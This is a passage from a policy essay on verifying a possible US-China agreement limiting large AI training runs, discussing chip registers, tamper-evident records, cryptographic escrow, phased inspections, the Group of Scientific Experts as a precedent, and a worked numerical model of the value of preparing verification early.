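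None of these announcements includes a limit on training runs, a right of inspection or an exchange of data about chips. An incident channel could help with accidents, which both governments have reasons to report, but a state hiding a breakout would not use it. The understanding on military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to examine the software inside a rival's command systems. Both leaders could therefore endorse it without giving up much. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention, which was also hard to verify, on a similar basis in 1972.

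Neither China nor the United States is known to have proposed a strict verification regime, so the missing verification terms do not show that either refused one. Statements by American officials are better evidence of the limits on agreement. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent argued in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible, and events so far have matched that judgment.

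The leaders' priorities could change quickly. In early 1985, few people expected Soviet officers to be escorting American inspectors around missile bases three years later. The September summit produced modest working groups and crisis channels, but an analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) saw them as an attempt to make stability between the US and China more durable. Officials who already meet regularly would be better placed to negotiate a limit if their leaders came to want one.

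Competition over chips is making a strict regime harder to build. The September talks left out export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls again and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Export controls limit how much computing power China could devote to a secret project today. But American sales records don't cover the chips China makes for itself, so a later agreement would depend on Chinese records to account for them.

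## Building the means of verification before settling the standard

States that cannot agree on a strict standard could still build the registers, instruments and institutions that strict verification needs, and decide later how intensively to use them. These measures would do little to stop cheating in the meantime. They are meant to ensure that parties that start with a lax standard can still tighten it if they learn that the danger is real.

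Some of the necessary tools do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that governments cannot yet rely on, such as on-chip meters that count computation and cryptographic proofs that a training run complied with the rules. But states could start on other measures now.

### Registers of chips

A chip register records where each AI chip is and who owns it. It is the most urgent measure, because monitors would struggle to reconstruct the missing records later.

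Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could track new chips because so few companies can make them. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. If they tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring chips in known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

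Harack and colleagues advise states to start tracking chips even if they keep the results to themselves. A private national register needs no other state's consent and reveals nothing to a rival, but it also gives the rival no reason to believe it. A shared register would be more convincing, though it would also reveal how much computing power a state has and where an attacker could find it. Neither kind shows what the chips are doing, so a state could register every chip it owned and then use them for a forbidden run.

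Automatic chip tracking is not yet secure. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper explains that a chip could prove its rough location by exchanging signals with several distant servers, which would time the replies. But a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake the location. An early chip register would therefore have to rely on sales records and visits. MIRI thinks inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately.

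Advance tracking would also save time once an agreement began. In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose that monitors reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest clusters would take two years, though the draft sets a 120-day deadline. These dates roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. Monitors could meet the first date only if they already knew where the largest clusters were, so Scher and colleagues want governments to be watching every cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

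### Records that monitors can open later

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap an AI cluster's network traffic and process it for later checking in a way both sides could trust. The resulting tamper-evident record, which nobody could alter without leaving a trace, would preserve evidence of what a declared cluster had done. The design does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

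Harack and colleagues expect that most ways of making hardware tamper-evident would not affect the inspected state's security. Cameras and motion sensors can show that someone has opened a cabinet without revealing what the chips inside are computing. Other sensors need more care, because someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it. Measuring total power use over longer periods does not carry the same danger.

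States could also use what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic escrow. A state applies a mathematical function to a document, such as a list of its data centres, to produce a short code. It gives the other side only the code, which does not reveal the document. If the state later produces the document, the other side can apply the same function and confirm that nobody has changed it. The state could disclose its records one entry at a time, on a schedule or in response to a challenge, and the parties could shorten the delay before disclosure as they came to trust the arrangement.

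The code proves that the document is unchanged, but not that it was true. Harack and colleagues warn that a false entry could go unnoticed for a long time unless each party opens some entries, chosen at random or by the other side. Suppose a state seals 1,000 entries separately and 20 are false. Opening 50 at random would give a roughly 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. These checks would not expose a data centre that the state had left off the list. But if monitors later found that data centre by other means, its absence from the list would show that the state had concealed it.

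The parties also have to decide who keeps the documents. A state that hands over only codes can destroy an incriminating document before anyone asks for it. If it hands over encrypted copies, the evidence survives, but its rival might break the encryption years later with better computers.

Stored records can help prove a past violation, but they do not stop a breakout under way. If monitors could open records only after six months, they would get their first evidence of a four-month training run two months after it had finished. Harack and colleagues think this delay may sometimes be worth accepting, because inspected states often want it. The prospect of later exposure may also deter a government that expects to go on dealing with its rivals as equals, but hardly one that expects a decisive advantage. Recording equipment is therefore much more useful if the parties can quickly switch it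 from storing data to reporting it live.

### Shared equipment and a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues think that with several months of focused work, engineers might design and deploy monitoring devices outside the AI chips. New features inside the chips would take years, because owners would first have to replace much of their hardware. Simple external devices also don't need the most advanced factories, so the two sides could make them together and check that they had no hidden functions.

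Joint testing before an agreement would show both governments what the devices could detect and what information they leaked. It would also show a potential violator what the devices missed. One way to reduce this risk is to use several devices that work independently. In Harack and colleagues' example, a violator with a 20 per cent chance of defeating one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another has only a 1 per cent chance of defeating both. The benefit would be smaller if both mechanisms had the same weakness.

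For the most sensitive checks, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect, probably in a third country. The inspected state would bring the data behind its earlier codes. Software approved by both sides would confirm that the data matched those codes, test whether the computations had broken the rules, and report only the result. But the data centre could not check a computation that nobody had recorded.

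It may also be impossible to make such a data centre secure enough. Harack and colleagues say that builders could start immediately, but that some security problems have no publicly known solution. Each government might insist on a right to wipe the computers' memory if it feared an attack. A violator could then use that right to destroy evidence, although the other side would notice. An early attempt to build the data centre would be useful even if it failed, because negotiators would know not to design an agreement that depended on it.

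Organisations have already tried less ambitious versions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack thinks existing hardware for this work is probably good enough for commercial models. Trusting it with state secrets would be rash, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

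Harack and colleagues estimate that if states waited until they needed this equipment, a crash programme would take about a year to cover a few key data centres and one to three years to cover many more. Preparing in advance could save much of that time. A cheaper measure is to keep new AI data centres away from weapons factories and other sensitive sites. This reveals nothing to a rival and would let a government later admit inspectors without also showing them its weapons.

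### Gradual implementation

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to phase in verification. The parties could start with long delays before anyone opens sealed records, then shorten the delays. They could exempt a few sites at first and reduce the number later. They could also let inspectors from a trusted third party do the early work, then gradually replace them with inspectors from the rival state. Harack and colleagues explain that states especially fear sudden shifts in power against them, but do not try to work out how small each step would have to be to reassure everyone.

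Exemptions are the riskiest of these, because a violator could carry out its breakout at an exempt site. The parties would have to keep the number of exempt chips below what a dangerous training run needs, and keep lowering it as algorithms improved. A rival would also learn something from the size of the exemption about how much computing power a state devotes to military AI.

Scher and colleagues set out a longer route in six stages:

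1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and AI research, declare a limited amount of what they find, and fund work on verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Each year they confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are, but do not share model weights or algorithms. They also give notice of major training runs.
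3. They negotiate a ban on training above the limit, along with rules for chips and research, and test methods of checking how chips are used. Other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on AI alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

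Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and would prefer the full agreement soon. Besides the spread of chips, they worry that waiting would give governments time to build secret data centres. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that technical changes could make it less so. The stages are a concession to politics. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI says it does not expect countries to go straight to the agreement, but that a crisis or a near miss could change their minds quickly.

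The route has the right order for a readiness plan. Chip tracking comes in the first stage, when it requires little trust, and the most intrusive checks come after both governments have tested them. But no stage has a deadline, and a government that completes one has no obligation to start the next. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 resembles part of the second stage, yet they have announced no exchange of chip data, which belongs to the first. They could complete the easier diplomatic steps and still not know where the chips are when they want strict verification.

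### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists have worked out how to verify a treaty before governments were ready to negotiate it. After the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions, Sweden proposed an international group to study how to detect them. The Conference on Disarmament (1991), the negotiating forum in Geneva, dates the group to a decision of 22 July 1976. The group, made up mostly of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and neutral countries, became known as the Group of Scientific Experts.

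They worked out how national seismic stations could share their measurements through international data centres. One of their reports to the Conference on Disarmament included a draft operating manual for the data centres and instructions for a trial of the whole system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) covers three large trials. The last was under way while governments negotiated the comprehensive test ban, and *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) presented the trial's lessons in January 1996, eight months before the treaty opened for signature.

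The group's work shows that rivals can cooperate on verification without first agreeing on a standard. Its members could work out what a network would detect and leave governments to decide whether that was enough. When governments finally negotiated, they could build on a working system, whereas in 1958 they had argued about a theoretical one.

There is also some evidence that they could have built the means of verification much earlier. Nobody built the global network that experts designed in 1958, but even without it, seismologists could monitor underground tests by the late 1960s as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. By one later assessment, the network would have done about ten times better. If the network had existed, the dispute over inspections might have mattered less, although some American officials would still have opposed a complete ban.

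The group's record on speed is less encouraging. It worked for twenty years, and the treaty it helped to prepare has still not entered into force. The seismologists were trying to detect explosions of the same strength in 1996 as in 1976. By contrast, if the computation needed to train an AI system to a given capability falls sixfold a year, a training run may need only a thirty-sixth as much after two years. Daley therefore wants an AI counterpart to work in short cycles that its members can revise, perhaps starting with national or unofficial exercises. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each verification system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Daley also points out that the seismologists could rely on an established arms control forum, which AI does not have.

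### The value of readiness in the worked example

The two-period example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. In it, readiness lets parties that start with lax verification tighten it later, which they otherwise could not do. If strict verification costs 10 per period, this cuts their expected loss from 36 to 20.8, so readiness is worth up to 15.2 to them.

Nearly all of the remaining loss of 20.8 comes from the chance of a decisive breakout in the first period. Having the equipment ready does not reduce that chance, because the parties are not yet using it for strict verification. If a rival would accept strict verification from the start, the loss would be 11, so preparing to become strict later would be a poor substitute.

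The comparison changes when strict verification is more expensive.

| Cost of strictness per period | Strict start | Lax start, with foreclosure | Lax start, with readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 27.5 | 36 | 22 |
| 40 | 44 | 36 | 23.2 |

The last column leaves out what the parties would spend on readiness. At a cost of 25, readiness switches the better choice from a strict start to a lax one but saves only 5.5, so the parties should spend no more than that on it. At a cost of 40, it would save 12.8.

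These figures also hold only if readiness works perfectly. If it cut the chance of foreclosure only from 100 to 50 per cent, the loss would be 28.4 when strictness costs 10, and readiness would be worth 7.6 instead of 15.2. The result is the same if the equipment always works but the rival has a 50 per cent chance of blocking its use. The parties could reduce the risk of blocking by agreeing at the start what evidence would bring stricter rules into force without a new negotiation.

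### Intrusion, refusal and delay

A government might refuse readiness measures for the same reasons it would refuse strict verification. A shared register would expose its computing capacity, and joint tests would give its rival information about its data centres. China, for example, might not want to reveal how many American chips it had acquired despite export controls. A government that never wanted a limit on AI could also object to verification equipment because it would make a limit easier to enforce.

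The objection is strong against shared registers and live monitoring, but weak against national registers and sealed records, which reveal little until someone opens them. In the example, asking for readiness is worthwhile if it keeps at least 72 per cent of the original chance of signing a lax agreement. An original chance of 80 per cent could therefore fall to 58 per cent, or only to 63 per cent if readiness added a loss of 5. These figures assume, as before, that a refusal leaves the parties with no agreement and an expected loss of 75.

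Preparation can also become an excuse for delay. Governments that dislike an agreement can ask for another trial, and technical talks let them appear to cooperate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke off their talks on a comprehensive test ban in 1980, but the Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting. Its work preserved knowledge that negotiators needed in the 1990s, though it did not bring the talks back sooner.

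Suppose the parties in the example spent the first period building equipment without any agreement, then adopted strict verification in the second if they learned that the danger was real. With a 0.5 chance that some state reached the dangerous capability in the first period, their expected loss would be 50.5. If they signed a lax agreement at once, their expected loss would be 36, even if the agreement ruled out strict verification for good. On these numbers, governments that could sign a lax agreement now should not wait for the equipment.
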